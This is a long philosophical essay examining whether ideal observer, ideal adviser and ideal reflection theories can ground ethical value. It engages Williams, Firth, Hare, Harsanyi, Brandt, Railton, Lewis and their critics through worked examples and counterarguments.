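Ethical realists say that the scholar and the politician may be disagreeing about an independent truth. Derek Parfit defended such a view in *On What Matters* (2011). He held that some things give us reasons whatever we want, and that we can recognise truths about these reasons by thinking, even though the truths have no causal effects. He also expected people to have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting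 influences.

If Parfit is right, values have something close to the way out that Williams finds for science. People who reflected well would agree because they had recognised the same truths, and anyone who reached a different conclusion would have made a mistake.

Critics doubt that truths which cause nothing can explain what anyone believes. A realist can reply that someone may believe agony is bad because they understand what it is like and see that this gives them a reason to avoid it. This reply is plausible for agony but less persuasive for chastity, where the elder will also say that he simply sees the reason. The realist may suspect that the elder's upbringing has distorted his judgement, but to show this she needs some sign of distortion other than his disagreement with her.

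Whatever its merits, the realist answer creates a serious problem for a theory that was supposed to do without independent values. If agony is bad whatever anyone would think after reflection, the disapproval of ideal reflectors isn't what makes it bad. Accepting this means giving up the constitutive reading for the evidential one, on which ideal reflection is only a way to find out what is valuable. The theorist must then explain what these independent truths are and how we know them, though the theory tied value to attitudes in large part to avoid those questions.

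She might accept just one truth about values that doesn't depend on attitudes, for instance that impartial reflection has more authority than partial reflection, and let attitudes determine the rest. This would give her procedure some content that people couldn't reject without error. But she would then need a reason to deny that there are other such truths, like the truth that agony is bad.

### The route through human nature

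Williams leaves open one form of objectivity that doesn't require independent ethical truths, which would ground ethical life in human nature. Given that human beings need to share a social world, he asks whether anything we could know about their needs and basic motives would show which social world is best for them. Such a grounding would only have to show what sort of ethical life suits human beings in general, without giving every individual a reason to be ethical at all.

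Success would differ from success in science because the important agreement would be practical, though psychology and the social sciences would contribute. People would come to share a way of life and the desires that belong to it, and agreement in their ethical beliefs would largely follow. Only one very general ethical belief would count as knowledge in its own right at this level, namely that a certain kind of life is best for human beings. Other ethical truths would not follow directly from it. If the best life includes gratitude, for example, people would have good reason to use that concept, but whether Anna should be grateful to her neighbour would still depend on what the neighbour had done.

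The agreement would also have to be uncoerced, as Williams's Martian example is meant to show. If the Martians had to keep reminding us of the threat, or invent a myth to justify our new way of life, our agreement would be no evidence of what suits us. But if they could leave and we went on living stably and reflectively, they would have given us a satisfactory way of life, though perhaps only one of several. A constitutive theorist could adopt this as a test of her own standard, because it depends on whether people can live with the result after thinking about it, not on whether the result matches any independent values.

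Williams doubts that human nature would single out one way of life, even for people in a particular social situation. He mentions the variety of human excellences, and also that how we understand our situation depends partly on which ethical options we can see. An employer who has never thought of her workers as possible partners may see a dispute as being about fair wages, while someone else sees it as being about who should own the firm. So a theory of human needs can't simply take the situation as given and work out the best response to it.

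The project would also have a limited scope. Its conclusions would come from human nature, so it would mainly be about human beings, and other animals would at most benefit from it. Anyone who thinks an animal's suffering matters as directly as a person's would ask why human needs should be central.

Roger Teichmann, writing in the collection that Queloz's review discusses, is more hopeful. He traces part of Williams's pessimism to Williams's view that reasons for action depend on the agent's desires. Teichmann argues that when people deliberate about whether to do something, they are also deliberating about whether to want to do it, so they can't usually take the desire for granted. He thinks grounding ethics in human well-being looks more promising without Williams's view of reasons.

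If Teichmann is right, facts about well-being might give a person reason to change what she wants, which would help explain why the results should have authority over her. But it would not reduce the number of ways human beings can live well, and the scholar and the politician may each have found one.

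## Can an impartial ideal observer choose anything?

The scholar and the politician each judge from within a life they already prefer, so we might ask how someone with no stake in either life would judge. Roderick Firth gave the best known modern account of such a judge in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). His formula, that an act is wrong if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, makes no reference to the speaker or her society. So if one person calls whaling wrong and someone from a whaling town calls it permissible, they are making incompatible claims about how the same observers would react. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory because it can explain such genuine disagreements.

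Firth didn't want to pick the observer's traits to suit his own moral views. He looked at how people ordinarily try to settle ethical questions, and at their reasons for distrusting a judge, and imagined someone without those faults. The observer has these traits:

- *Omniscience about non-ethical facts.* People distrust a judge who lacks information. Firth couldn't ask for the relevant facts only, because deciding which facts are relevant to whether an act is wrong is already an ethical question. He also had to leave out ethical facts, since an observer who knew those would have nothing left for his reactions to settle.
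- *Omnipercipience.* Someone can know that a flood killed four hundred people and hardly take it in. Firth's observer pictures every fact, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if he were perceiving them.
- *Disinterestedness.* A mother shouldn't judge a singing contest that her daughter has entered. Firth ruled out *particular* interests, which are interests whose object nobody can describe without a name or a word like "my". Wanting my daughter to win is a particular interest, but wanting the best singer to win is not.
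- *Dispassionateness.* The observer has no emotions towards particular people as such, for instance jealousy, self-love or personal hatred.
- *Consistency.* He reacts in the same way whenever he considers the same act.
- *Normality in other respects.* He resembles a normal person in everything that the other traits leave open.

Firth also had to say which kind of reaction counts. If the reaction were a belief that the act is wrong, the word "wrong" would reappear in its own definition. He therefore looked for a reaction we could identify without ethical terms, such as experiencing the situation as demanding or forbidding something.

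### The missing motive

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams objects that an ideal observer has no reason to choose anything if impartiality is his only motivation. Even with a further motive, he could just as well set out to thwart people's wishes wherever he can, unless he is benevolent or at least in favour of people getting what they want.

Suppose that a new reservoir would supply a town with water and flood a village of two hundred people. The observer knows how deep the water will be and how much the villagers will miss their homes, and he has no relatives in either place. Neither his knowledge nor his impartiality inclines him towards building the reservoir or leaving the valley alone. A second observer, who liked to see people lose their homes and didn't care whose, would be just as impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality distinguishes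 impartiality in the broadest sense, which is a formal notion, from *moral* impartiality, which is substantive and disputed. Firth's definition of disinterestedness is close to the formal notion, since it rules out some influences on a judgement without supplying any others.

Someone who cared about nothing would have no more reason to approve of the reservoir than to build it, so a defender would gain little by pointing out that Firth's observer only has to react, not choose.

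The better reply to Williams is that Firth's observer does care about things. Firth excluded only particular interests, so the observer can still have a general wish that people not suffer, and if he is otherwise normal he presumably has one. Williams quotes the phrase "otherwise normal" and calls it a little quaint, but he doesn't ask whether being otherwise normal would give the observer a motive to choose. His objection works against an observer who is only informed and impartial, but Firth's observer also has the other traits of a normal person.

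Richard Brandt seems to have understood the theory in this fuller way. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, quotes the merits Brandt listed in a 1955 discussion of Firth. One is that the theory explains why our feelings, "and especially our sympathies", are properly engaged when we think about ethics. Another is that it explains why people value advice from someone knowledgeable and impartial. The first merit would be hard to understand if the observer had no sympathies. In his 1959 book *Ethical Theory*, Brandt required full information and vivid imagination about the options being compared, rather than omniscience, along with impartiality and a calm frame of mind. But he kept the requirement that the judge be otherwise normal.

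### What "otherwise normal" brings in

If normality supplies the motive, much depends on what "normal" means. It could mean psychologically usual among human beings. Most people dislike seeing others in pain, so observers who are normal in this sense will probably agree in condemning torture for fun. But many normal people also want wrongdoers to suffer, even when the punishment deters nobody, and many other normal people find that wish ugly. Firth's formula requires that *any* ideal observer react in the same way, so if this difference survives full information, the theory gives no verdict on retribution.

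A theorist could get a verdict by counting fewer people as normal, perhaps only those who are psychologically healthy or mature. She would then have to say whether a mature person wants revenge, which is close to the question she started with. So "otherwise normal" can be too broad to settle the disputed cases, or so narrow that it assumes an answer to them. In the undisputed cases, the phrase brings in a human outlook. An intelligent species that felt nothing for its injured members would have its own normal observers, and Firth's theory gives no reason to prefer our observers to theirs, except that we are the ones using the word "wrong".

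It's also unclear what remains of a normal person once Firth has removed all attachments to particular people. People usually learn to care about strangers by first caring about a parent, a sister or a friend. Someone who had never loved anybody in particular would be very unusual, and might have little sympathy for people in general.

Normality also affects whether anyone can know what an ideal observer would think. Critics object that ordinary people can't take up an omniscient being's point of view. Kawall replies that they only have to predict the observer's reactions, as a zoologist can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. He adds that the theory states what makes acts right and doesn't tell people to imagine being the observer whenever they make a decision. He thinks a decent and well-informed person's judgement will match the observer's in ordinary cases.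 Kawall says we have no reason to take seriously the worry that an omniscient observer's view of a white lie would depend on the weather on a distant planet.

That seems a fair answer to the demand for certainty, but it assumes that the observer is like us. We can predict that he will disapprove of torture only if his sensibility resembles ours, and Williams's objection was that knowledge and impartiality don't guarantee this. Kawall's own proposal deals with the problem by making the observer virtuous, so that an action is right if an "unimpaired, omniscient virtuous observer" would deem it right. He acknowledges that this needs an independent account of the virtues. In the meantime, he suggests learning from people like Dorothy Day, who helped found the Catholic Worker movement and spent her life among the poor. Day is a good example for anyone who already values compassion, but a society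 of warriors would choose someone else and expect the virtuous observer to agree with that person.

Kawall's dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), has a more elaborate way of choosing the traits. Psychologically healthy human beings pick out a group of semi-ideal observers, and the fully ideal observers have whatever traits this group would consider ideal. The extra stage reduces the influence of actual people's mistakes on the final description, but the procedure still starts from a standard of human psychological health.

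### Adding benevolence

A more direct repair is to add the missing motive to the observer's description. Campbell (2018) defends a spectator who is properly informed, rational, benevolent and "otherwise minimal". With "minimal" in place of "normal", the theory no longer depends on what most people happen to be like, and benevolence is explicitly what motivates the spectator's choices. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, likewise argues that the judge must have passions because passions motivate.

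A benevolent observer can choose, but benevolence alone doesn't determine how he should weigh one person's good against another's. He will want the town to have water and the villagers to keep their homes, even when only one is possible. Suppose a nurse has enough painkiller either to spare Anna ten hours of pain or to spare three other patients four hours each. Two benevolent observers could disagree about whom she should help. One who wants as little total pain as possible will prefer to help the three, because that prevents twelve hours of pain rather than ten. One who is most concerned about whoever would be worst off will prefer to help Anna.

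The repair also leaves out values that don't consist in anyone's welfare. Suppose a woman promised a dying friend that she would keep his letters private, and a biographer now offers to publish them. Nobody living would mind, and readers would enjoy them, so a purely benevolent observer would have no objection to publication. Someone who takes loyalty to the dead seriously will say that Campbell's spectator fails to see why the promise matters, and it is hard to say what fact this objector has missed.

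Some concern for other people's suffering appears in nearly every ethical outlook we know of, so it would be an exaggeration to call benevolence a local taste. The claim that benevolence should be the observer's *only* motive, or that it should take one particular form, belongs to a narrower outlook.

### Hare's attempt to get benevolence from knowledge

R. M. Hare thought that a theorist could reach benevolence without adding it. If he was right, anyone who uses moral language and knows enough will end up caring equally about everybody, and nobody can dismiss this as one outlook among others. Williams discusses the argument as Hare gave it in *Moral Thinking* (1981). It has five steps:

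1. If I judge that I ought to do something to you, I must accept that anyone ought to do the same in relevantly similar circumstances, including circumstances in which I am the one it happens to.
2. To accept this sincerely, I need to know what it would be like for me to be in your position, with your preferences.
3. I can't fully know this unless I *now* acquire a preference, as strong as yours, about what should happen if I were in your position.
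4. If I do this for everyone affected, I will have preferences corresponding to all of theirs. I can't discount any on ethical grounds, because my ethical views are under examination too.
5. All I can do is compare the strength of the preferences and choose whatever satisfies them best overall.

Hare gives the example of a driver who wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. Suppose her desire to park has a strength of five, and the cyclist's desire that nobody move the bicycle has a strength of two. Once she has fully imagined being the cyclist, she has both desires and moves the bicycle. If the cyclist's desire had a strength of eight, she would leave the bicycle alone. In both cases she reaches the utilitarian answer as if she were choosing between two desires of her own.

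Williams calls someone who does this for the whole population the *World Agent*. Hare had his own ideal observer, the "archangel", and accepted that his theory is equivalent to an ideal observer theory of this kind.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Williams thinks is false even when only one person is involved. He knows that if his house were on fire he would want, more than almost anything, to get his family out, so he takes precautions now. But his present desire to be able to escape is much weaker than the desire he would have in the fire, and it would be irrational for it to be as strong, since a fire is unlikely.

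Williams's example of the sadist is a stronger objection. A cruel person, like a sympathetic one, understands how another person feels, which distinguishes him from someone who is merely brutal or indifferent. Yet he has no wish to help at all, not even one outweighed by his enjoyment of suffering. Hare replied that his own claim is true of "know" in the sense that moral thinking demands. Williams answers that moral thinking demands nothing except knowledge, and that any knowledge it can use "may be turned against it".

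If Williams is right about this, Hare's observer gets his benevolence from the special sense of "know", and the problem of the missing motive returns. The first step is also open to question. J. L. Mackie argued that moral language commits its users at most to the rule that the bare difference between you and me doesn't matter. Someone can accept that rule and still hold that everyone, herself included, should live by certain ideals, whatever others would prefer. Hare once admitted that a Nazi could consistently accept "let me be killed if I were a Jew". He later thought that full identification would make the Nazi give this up, because the Nazi would acquire each victim's preference against antisemitism, but that reply again relies on the third step.

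### Counting the prejudiced

If the third step is sound after all, the World Agent has everyone's preferences, including those of prejudiced people. Suppose a policy of persecution takes 60 units of satisfaction from its one victim and gives one unit to each of *n* prejudiced people. The net result is *n* − 60 units.

| Prejudiced people | Their total gain | Victim's loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
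| 10 | 10 | 60 | −50 |
| 59 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 61 | 61 | 60 | +1 |
| 600 | 600 | 60 | +540 |

The verdict changes at sixty prejudiced people, although the victim's situation is the same. The same ratio applies with more victims. If everyone outside the minority is prejudiced and each of them gets one unit from the whole policy, the minority loses its protection when it makes up less than one in 61 of the population.

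Hare generally answered cases like this by saying they are far-fetched. In the real world, he argued, persecution hurts its victims enormously, and people do best to oppose it firmly without working out the sum each time. Williams says that it doesn't matter how likely the case is. The number of racists shouldn't bear on whether racism is acceptable, even when the victims' suffering outweighs the racists' pleasure. The World Agent would judge persecution in front of 59 racists barely wrong, and would count their pleasure in its favour.

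John Harsanyi, an economist, argued for utilitarianism by a related route. He asked which society someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being any of its members, with that person's circumstances and preferences. If the *n* members have satisfaction levels *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, the expected value of the choice is their average, (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. Self-interest under uncertainty takes the place of sympathy, so the chooser doesn't have to feel everyone's preferences at once. But she will tolerate persecution at the same point as the World Agent. With one victim and sixty prejudiced people, she has a 1 in 61 chance of losing 60 units and a 60 in 61 chance of gaining one, so the expected value of persecution is zero.

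Harsanyi avoided this result by refusing to count antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. The sixty units of gain then drop out, and persecution is wrong however many people enjoy it. This is surely the right verdict, but Williams complains that Harsanyi doesn't explain how to define an antisocial preference and, judging by his reasons, seems to mean one that conflicts with utilitarianism. If so, the exclusion presupposes the standard. A theorist could avoid making an ethical judgement by excluding every preference about how other people fare. But that would exclude a father's wish for his son to recover as well as the racist's wish.

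Both theories also correct preferences that rest on false beliefs or confusion, which would remove some prejudice. Williams argues that this doesn't fit Hare's idea of identification. Suppose a patient refuses a drug because he wrongly thinks it is poison. If I imagine being him in every respect, I share his mistake and don't want the drug either. The World Agent instead takes on the patient's preference, corrects it and decides that he should have the drug. This paternalism may well serve the patient's interests, but it needs a justification that identifying with him doesn't provide.

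### The separateness of persons

A person can sensibly accept one large harm in exchange for many small benefits. If sixty pleasant afternoons are worth a painful operation to her, she receives the benefits that make up for her pain. But when the victim of persecution suffers and sixty other people are pleased, the victim is not compensated. Critics of utilitarianism say that it ignores this difference, and Williams quotes John Findlay's remark that the separateness of persons is "the basic fact for morals".

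Williams also thinks the World Agent makes no sense even as a fiction. Anyone whose desires conflicted so badly would need further values to decide which of them mattered. If the World Agent takes these from the people whose preferences he has acquired, he gets the monk's values as well as the gambler's, and the same conflict recurs. The collection of preferences makes sense only if we remember that they belong to different people.

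In a 1984 exchange with Mackie, Hare replied that utilitarians don't forget that persons are separate. Having equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their equal interests, as a prudent person does with her own interests at different times. Someone can do this while knowing that one person will lose and another will gain.

This is a good answer to the charge of confusion. But the comparison with a prudent person also made adding up preferences look like the only option. If the preferences remain those of different people, an impartial judge has alternatives. She might refuse to impose a terrible loss on anybody for small benefits to others, or give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Hare would object that these policies don't weigh equal interests equally, and their defenders would reply that they treat *people* equally. An observer who is only impartial and informed can't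 tell which kind of equality matters.

### Taking on all the suffering in the world

Williams returned to the ideal observer in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay on whether it is a prejudice to care more about human beings than about other animals. Peter Singer and other utilitarians compare this preference to racism. People feel less sympathy for those who are further from them in space, family, nation or species. The ideal observer takes on all suffering equally, so considering his point of view should correct this bias.

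Williams holds that people can favour human beings without thinking that human beings matter more to the universe. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything is important or unimportant. Human beings matter more *to us*, and "it's a human being" can be a reason for rescuing someone from a fire without appeal to facts about language or intelligence.

Williams then argues that doing what the observer does, feeling every creature's suffering as vividly as one's own, would be an unendurable nightmare even for a few seconds. Someone who acted on what she had felt would annihilate the planet if she could. He also objects that the observer sees all the suffering that animals inflict on each other, so anyone guided by the observer should apparently be policing nature. Utilitarians reply that this would be a poor use of our time. Williams finds that unconvincing, because he thinks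 the very idea of policing nature misunderstands our relationship to it.

The annihilation argument applies most clearly to an observer who cares only about reducing suffering, and Williams says he is considering the simplest version. R. N. Smart made a similar objection in 1958 to the view that we should minimise suffering, since painlessly killing everyone would achieve this. An observer who also values enjoyment can avoid this conclusion. If the world contains 100 units of suffering and 150 of enjoyment, destroying it removes a surplus of 50. The objection about policing nature applies more widely, to any observer who gives full weight to animals' pain, including the pain predators cause. But it depends on sharing Williams's sense that intervening would be crazy, and some people think we should reduce suffering in the wild if we ever learn how.

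Other theorists can also draw on Kawall's distinction between what makes acts right and how people should deliberate. They can reply that an observer's reactions can settle what is right even if no human being could bear to share his experience. This reply helps Firth less, because his observer has to picture everything vividly while remaining an otherwise normal person. Dispassionateness wouldn't protect the observer, because it excludes only emotions about particular people, and horror at the world's suffering is general. A normal person in that state might not be a trustworthy judge.

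In the essay's broader argument, which doesn't depend on suffering, Williams calls it "a total illusion" that criteria from outside human life could license some of our concerns and condemn others. Sympathy for animals is itself a human disposition, and we can extend it because we already have it. To illustrate the alternative, he imagines benevolent aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They conclude that they must painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or perhaps even that the universe would be better without us. Someone who accepts only principles that any rational being could share might have to side with them, and if she hesitated, she couldn't be sure her hesitation wasn't another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left by then is "Which side are you on?"

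This question is an effective challenge to anyone who wants an observer with no trace of humanity, but it is a weaker argument against listening to the aliens. A slave-owning society could have asked its abolitionists the same question without answering their case. Williams would say that the abolitionists were relying on human sympathies and that the aliens need not be. That difference is real, and it means we would have to judge the aliens' case by human concerns, since we have no others, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about us.

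So the argument does not refute every ideal observer. Firth's normal observer and Kawall's virtuous one can both have recognisably human sensibilities, and their defenders can agree with Williams that there is no cosmic point of view. But those defenders can't then claim that the observer has authority over beings with a different sensibility.

### A more modest observer

Ben-Moshe accepts that cost and thinks Firth idealised too much, because we can't easily tell how a nearly divine being would react or why its reactions should matter to us. His own observer, based on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, is impartial, sympathetic and informed enough for the case at hand, but he doesn't add benevolence. On Smith's account, people are pleased when they can share another person's feelings and hurt when they can't, so sympathy already gives the spectator a basis for responding. A sadist, by contrast,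 understands what his victim feels but doesn't want to share it. The spectator also compares people's interests in the context of each person's own perspective, without merging everyone into a single agent.

Ben-Moshe considers a version of the empty-or-parochial dilemma. If the observer uses local standards, he can't correct them, and if he steps back from all of them, he has nothing to judge with. Ben-Moshe's proposed "middle road" is to leave most judgements to local standards but require those standards to take everyone's interests and points of view into account. The observer starts with a society's existing practices, such as how people greet each other or bring up their children, and rejects the ones that ignore some of the people affected.

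This gives the observer something to choose between, and it would condemn slavery and genocide. The theory also relies openly on what people already think morality is. Ben-Moshe quotes Charles Taliaferro, another defender of ideal observers, as holding that we can do no better than reflect on our ordinary moral judgements and intuitions. The theory draws both its impartiality and its sympathy from these. Ben-Moshe argues that the assumption is modest, because even slaveholders want an impartial judge for disputes among themselves.

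But a slaveholder who wants a fair hearing against his neighbour hasn't yet agreed to give his slaves one. To extend that hearing to people whom the society has excluded, Ben-Moshe relies on better information and on sympathy with them, though he says this psychological path may not be open to everyone. The requirement to take everyone into account also doesn't settle how much weight each person gets. Two societies might both consider the villagers and the townspeople, but one might build the reservoir because more people need water while the other refuses to drive anyone from their home. Ben-Moshe's observer could approve of each decision in the society that made it. If the village and the town lie on opposite sides of a border between the two societies, the observer has no local standard to apply.

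## Is a better-informed version of the person a safer standard?

Any motive that a theorist gives an impartial observer is open to dispute, because another observer could be just as impartial without it. *Ideal-adviser* theories avoid having to invent a motive by taking an actual person, improving her information and reasoning, and asking what she would then want. If Anna loves her garden and her brother, the improved Anna starts out loving them too and can base her choices on those attachments.

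Don Loeb criticises these theories, but he grants in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) that tying a person's good to her own motivations is very appealing. Without that tie, she could ask why she should take any interest in her good. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the ends by which we judge the success of a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. The motivations needn't be ones she already has, as with the man who would love pineapple if he tried it.

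### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that instead of arguing about what "good" means, we should ask which things it is rational to want. He called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy* or arise from it. In this therapy, a person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. The information includes what the science of her day accepts, whatever publicly available evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Nobody may praise or scold her during the process, or use evaluative language to sway her. Put as a biconditional (an "if and only if" claim), the theory is:

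> X is good for a person if and only if she would want X after cognitive psychotherapy.

Suppose a man grew up poor and still works seven days a week to save money he will never need. Brandt thought that early deprivation could leave people with exaggerated desires like this one. Now suppose that whenever the man feels the urge to take on more work, he pictures his savings, his modest expenses and the evenings he is missing. Brandt would call the urge irrational if doing this would make it fade, and rational if it would persist whatever the man pictured.

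Brandt's procedure isn't circular, because a psychologist could check whether someone had completed the therapy without first deciding what is worth wanting. But the man may have acquired his urge so early that no amount of thinking could remove it, and it would then be rational on Brandt's definition merely because it persists. A wish to humiliate one's rivals would be rational for the same reason if it survived the therapy. The therapy's results depend on a person's upbringing as well as on the facts, so two people with the same information could finish it with opposite desires.

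### Railton's adviser

Someone who knows everything has no use for a first-aid course. If Anna's good were whatever a fully informed Anna would want for herself, the course would be no good to the actual Anna, who may badly need it. Peter Railton avoided this problem in two papers of 1986, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*, by asking what the improved person would want for the actual one:

> X is good for a person if and only if she would want her actual self to want or pursue X, if she knew herself and her circumstances fully and vividly and made no errors in her thinking or choice of means.

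In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make his stomach worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this and wants him to drink clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie's stomach to settle because Lonnie does, and facts about Lonnie's body explain the rest of the advice.

These facts also help to explain error, which Williams thought was possible in science but missing in ethics. Lonnie will feel worse if he drinks the milk, but if he happens to try something clear, he will feel better and may come to want more of it. So facts about what is good for him help to explain why he changes his mind, and his ignorance of his own condition explains why he wanted the wrong drink. But this works because Lonnie already wants to feel better. If the scholar tries politics, hates it and goes back to her library, we learn something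 about her, but her experience gives the politician no reason to follow her.

Railton meant this as an account of a person's *non-moral* good. For moral questions he turned to a standpoint that counts everyone's interests equally, and that standpoint needs its own defence. Lonnie-Plus doesn't have to care about anyone Lonnie doesn't. If Lonnie were a contented torturer and more information didn't trouble him, Lonnie-Plus might only want him to become more skilled at torture.

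### Lewis on valuing

An addict may want his next dose and hate wanting it. In David Lewis's terms, he desires the dose but doesn't *value* it, because to value something is to desire to desire it. Lewis's ideal conditions for valuing are conditions of full imaginative acquaintance. Someone who wonders whether solitude is valuable shouldn't only collect facts about hermits. She should imagine as fully as she can what it would be like to live alone, and notice whether she then wants to want it. With these answers filled in, Lewis's schema becomes:

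> A thing of the right kind is a value if and only if, given full imaginative acquaintance with it, we would tend to desire to desire it.

Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, points out that this makes the connection between value and motivation quite indirect. People don't always want what they want to want, and what they want to want may change when they imagine it properly. We can expect someone to pursue what is valuable only if their desires fit together and their conditions are fairly close to ideal.

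Lewis's valuers can also keep attachments that Firth removed from his observer. Lewis thought that universalistic ethics was already "a betrayal of our particular affections". Nolan explains Lewis's understanding of more personal values using two letters Lewis wrote to the philosopher Philip Pettit in 1991. Anna could value friendship by wanting there to be more of it in the world, or by wanting to be a good friend herself. If Anna and Ben both value it in the second way, they share a value but have different aims, because she is trying to be good to her friends and he is trying to be good to his.

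This helps with the woman who promised a dying friend that she would keep his letters private. A purely benevolent observer saw no objection to publishing them, but she may want to be someone who keeps her word to her friends. It is less clear how Lewis could explain why she would heed a duty that conflicts with what she values. Nolan tentatively suggests that Lewis would have treated avoiding wrongdoing oneself as one more value that a person can pursue for herself.

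### When people would value different things

If everyone would value the same things under Lewis's conditions, "we" can mean all of us. If people would differ, it may mean only people like the speaker or, as Nolan notes, in the extreme case, only the speaker. In a companion paper to Lewis's, Michael Smith gave a related account of rightness, and he later argued that fully rational people would agree. Lewis didn't rely on agreement, and was willing to admit that nothing perfectly fits our idea of a value, though some things fit it well enough to be called values.

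A further worry concerns what would have been valuable if we had been different. Lewis denied that his theory makes other things values in that case, but he added that "it comes too close for comfort". In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, López de Sa (2006), who favours a broadly Lewisian theory, uses an example from comedy to explain the choice between two readings. Suppose our sense of humour had been so different that *The Simpsons* amused nobody. Most people would say it wouldn't then have been funny. This is the *flexible* reading, on which what is funny in an imagined situation depends on what people would be like in that situation. On the *rigid* reading, it depends on what we are actually like, so *The Simpsons* would still have been funny.

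The choice matters more for cruelty. On the flexible reading, cruelty would have been a value if we had been disposed to value it. The rigid reading avoids this. López de Sa prefers the flexible reading for values, but admits that his case rests on intuitions that a realist may not share. A theorist who prefers the rigid reading still faces the charge of parochialism, because people who valued cruelty could use their own word "value" rigidly too. They could then say, truly in their language, that cruelty would have been a value even if they had shared our aversion to it.

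Brandt's and Railton's theories are about one person's good at a time, so their limited scope is not a fault. It is more of a problem for Lewis, who offered an account of value in general. If the scholar and the politician would still differ after fully imagining both lives, Lewis can say what each values and what each population calls a value, but he can't say that either is mistaken.

Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, argues that realists can accept such differences, even though they may seem to show that value depends on attitudes. In Mark Schroeder's well-known example, Ronnie has a reason to go to a party because he loves dancing, while Bradley has a reason to stay away because he hates it. Kirwin compares cases like this to several people entering a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the waste paper, a botanist notices a rare orchid, and a detective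 notices that someone has cleaned the room suspiciously well. They notice different things, all of which are really there. Kirwin suggests that people may likewise differ in their ability to appreciate values that don't depend on their attitudes, so that one person is better at hearing what is good in classical music and another at hearing what is good in the blues.

Kirwin doesn't argue that such values exist, only that personal tastes are compatible with them. But her view also suggests a difficulty for the adviser. If value is as varied as she thinks, nobody needs to be good at appreciating all of it, yet an adviser who has to compare every life open to Anna seems to need that ability.

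### The same facts in different forms

J. David Velleman (1988) objected to Brandt that the same facts, represented differently, can lead a person to want different things. Anna may want an operation if her surgeon tells her that nine in ten patients survive it, but dread it if told that one in ten dies, although both statements give her the same information.

This example is too easy, since Anna can notice that the two figures are equivalent and discount the difference. Vivid representations are harder to deal with. Suppose one film shows the surgeon cutting, and another shows a patient a year later, walking in the hills. Both are accurate. Anna could watch both, but she would still have to divide her time between them, and one would be uppermost in her mind when she decided. A theorist could ask for a balanced presentation, but the theorist would then have to say how much attention the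 pain deserves compared with the recovery, which is close to saying how much each matters.

So Brandt's requirement of ideal vividness doesn't pick out one procedure, and neither does Railton's "fully and vividly informed". Lewis's account has the same problem, because two people can each imagine solitude in great detail, one by dwelling on the silence in the morning and the other on the silence at night.

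### Can one mind compare the lives?

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. Much of his case concerns how the adviser could get the information. She might read detailed reports of the lives open to Anna, but a report may not convey what it is like to raise a child or lose one's faith. If she has to live through the alternatives one after another, the earlier ones will change her experience of the later ones. One of Sobel's examples is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers. A woman who joins an Amish community after twenty years in Manhattan can't discover what it is like never to have known anything else.

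Sobel therefore considered an adviser who forgets each life before she starts the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Amnesia keeps the experiences separate while she is having them, but she still has to compare them afterwards. The sudden return of so many memories might overwhelm her. Even if she stayed sane, she would remember both being content in the Amish community and finding such a life stifling while living in Manhattan. It isn't obvious that these memories would give her a single point of view from which to rank the two lives.

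Connie Rosati (1995) similarly argued that what a life is like depends on the character of the person who leads it. A posting to a war zone might exhilarate Anna if she were bold and terrify her if she were timid. To know what it would be like for a bold Anna, the adviser may have to become bold herself. She may then remember her timidity with an embarrassment she never felt at the time. If she instead has no settled character, it is hard to see whose preferences she is expressing.

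People do compare very different lives. Someone who emigrated at thirty knows a good deal about living in two countries, even if her memories of the first have faded. A realist can treat her judgement as imperfect evidence of which life is better. On the constitutive reading, though, which life is better for her depends on how she would compare them under ideal conditions. If no mind could make that comparison, there is no ideal judgement for hers to approximate.

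### The order in which the adviser learns

Suppose the adviser can take in everything after all. Loeb further objects that her final motivations may depend on how she received the information, including the order. Say she tries the scholar's life and the politician's, and whichever comes first leaves her a little jaded, so she scores the first life 6 and the second 4. She then recommends whichever life she tried first, even though she ends up knowing the same facts in either order.

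A theorist could average the results over both orders, but then each life would average 5, leaving a tie. With ten lives, there would be 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders to average, and it isn't clear that they should all count equally. Some orders may help the adviser understand what comes later, as learning to read music helps with a score, while others may merely wear her out. The theorist needs a way to tell these orders apart that doesn't depend on knowing which ones lead to the right preferences.

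### Requiring less information

One reply is that advisers need only the information that bears on the choice at hand. Lonnie-Plus has to know about dehydration and milk, but he doesn't need to have lived as a monk. With this restriction, most of what Sobel and Rosati say about incompatible experiences no longer applies to choices like Lonnie's. It still applies when Anna is deciding whether to enter a convent, because the incompatible experiences bear directly on that choice.

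The theorist could also let the adviser consider two lives at a time. This is easier than surveying them all, but the resulting preferences may form a cycle. An adviser who has studied scholarship and politics might prefer scholarship. One who has studied politics and farming might prefer politics, while one who has studied farming and scholarship might prefer farming. Each life would then be worse than another, so none would be best for Anna.

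A more promising reply is to accept only the verdicts that don't depend on how the adviser learned the facts:

> X is good for a person if and only if, on every acceptable way of informing her, her informed self would want her actual self to want or pursue X.

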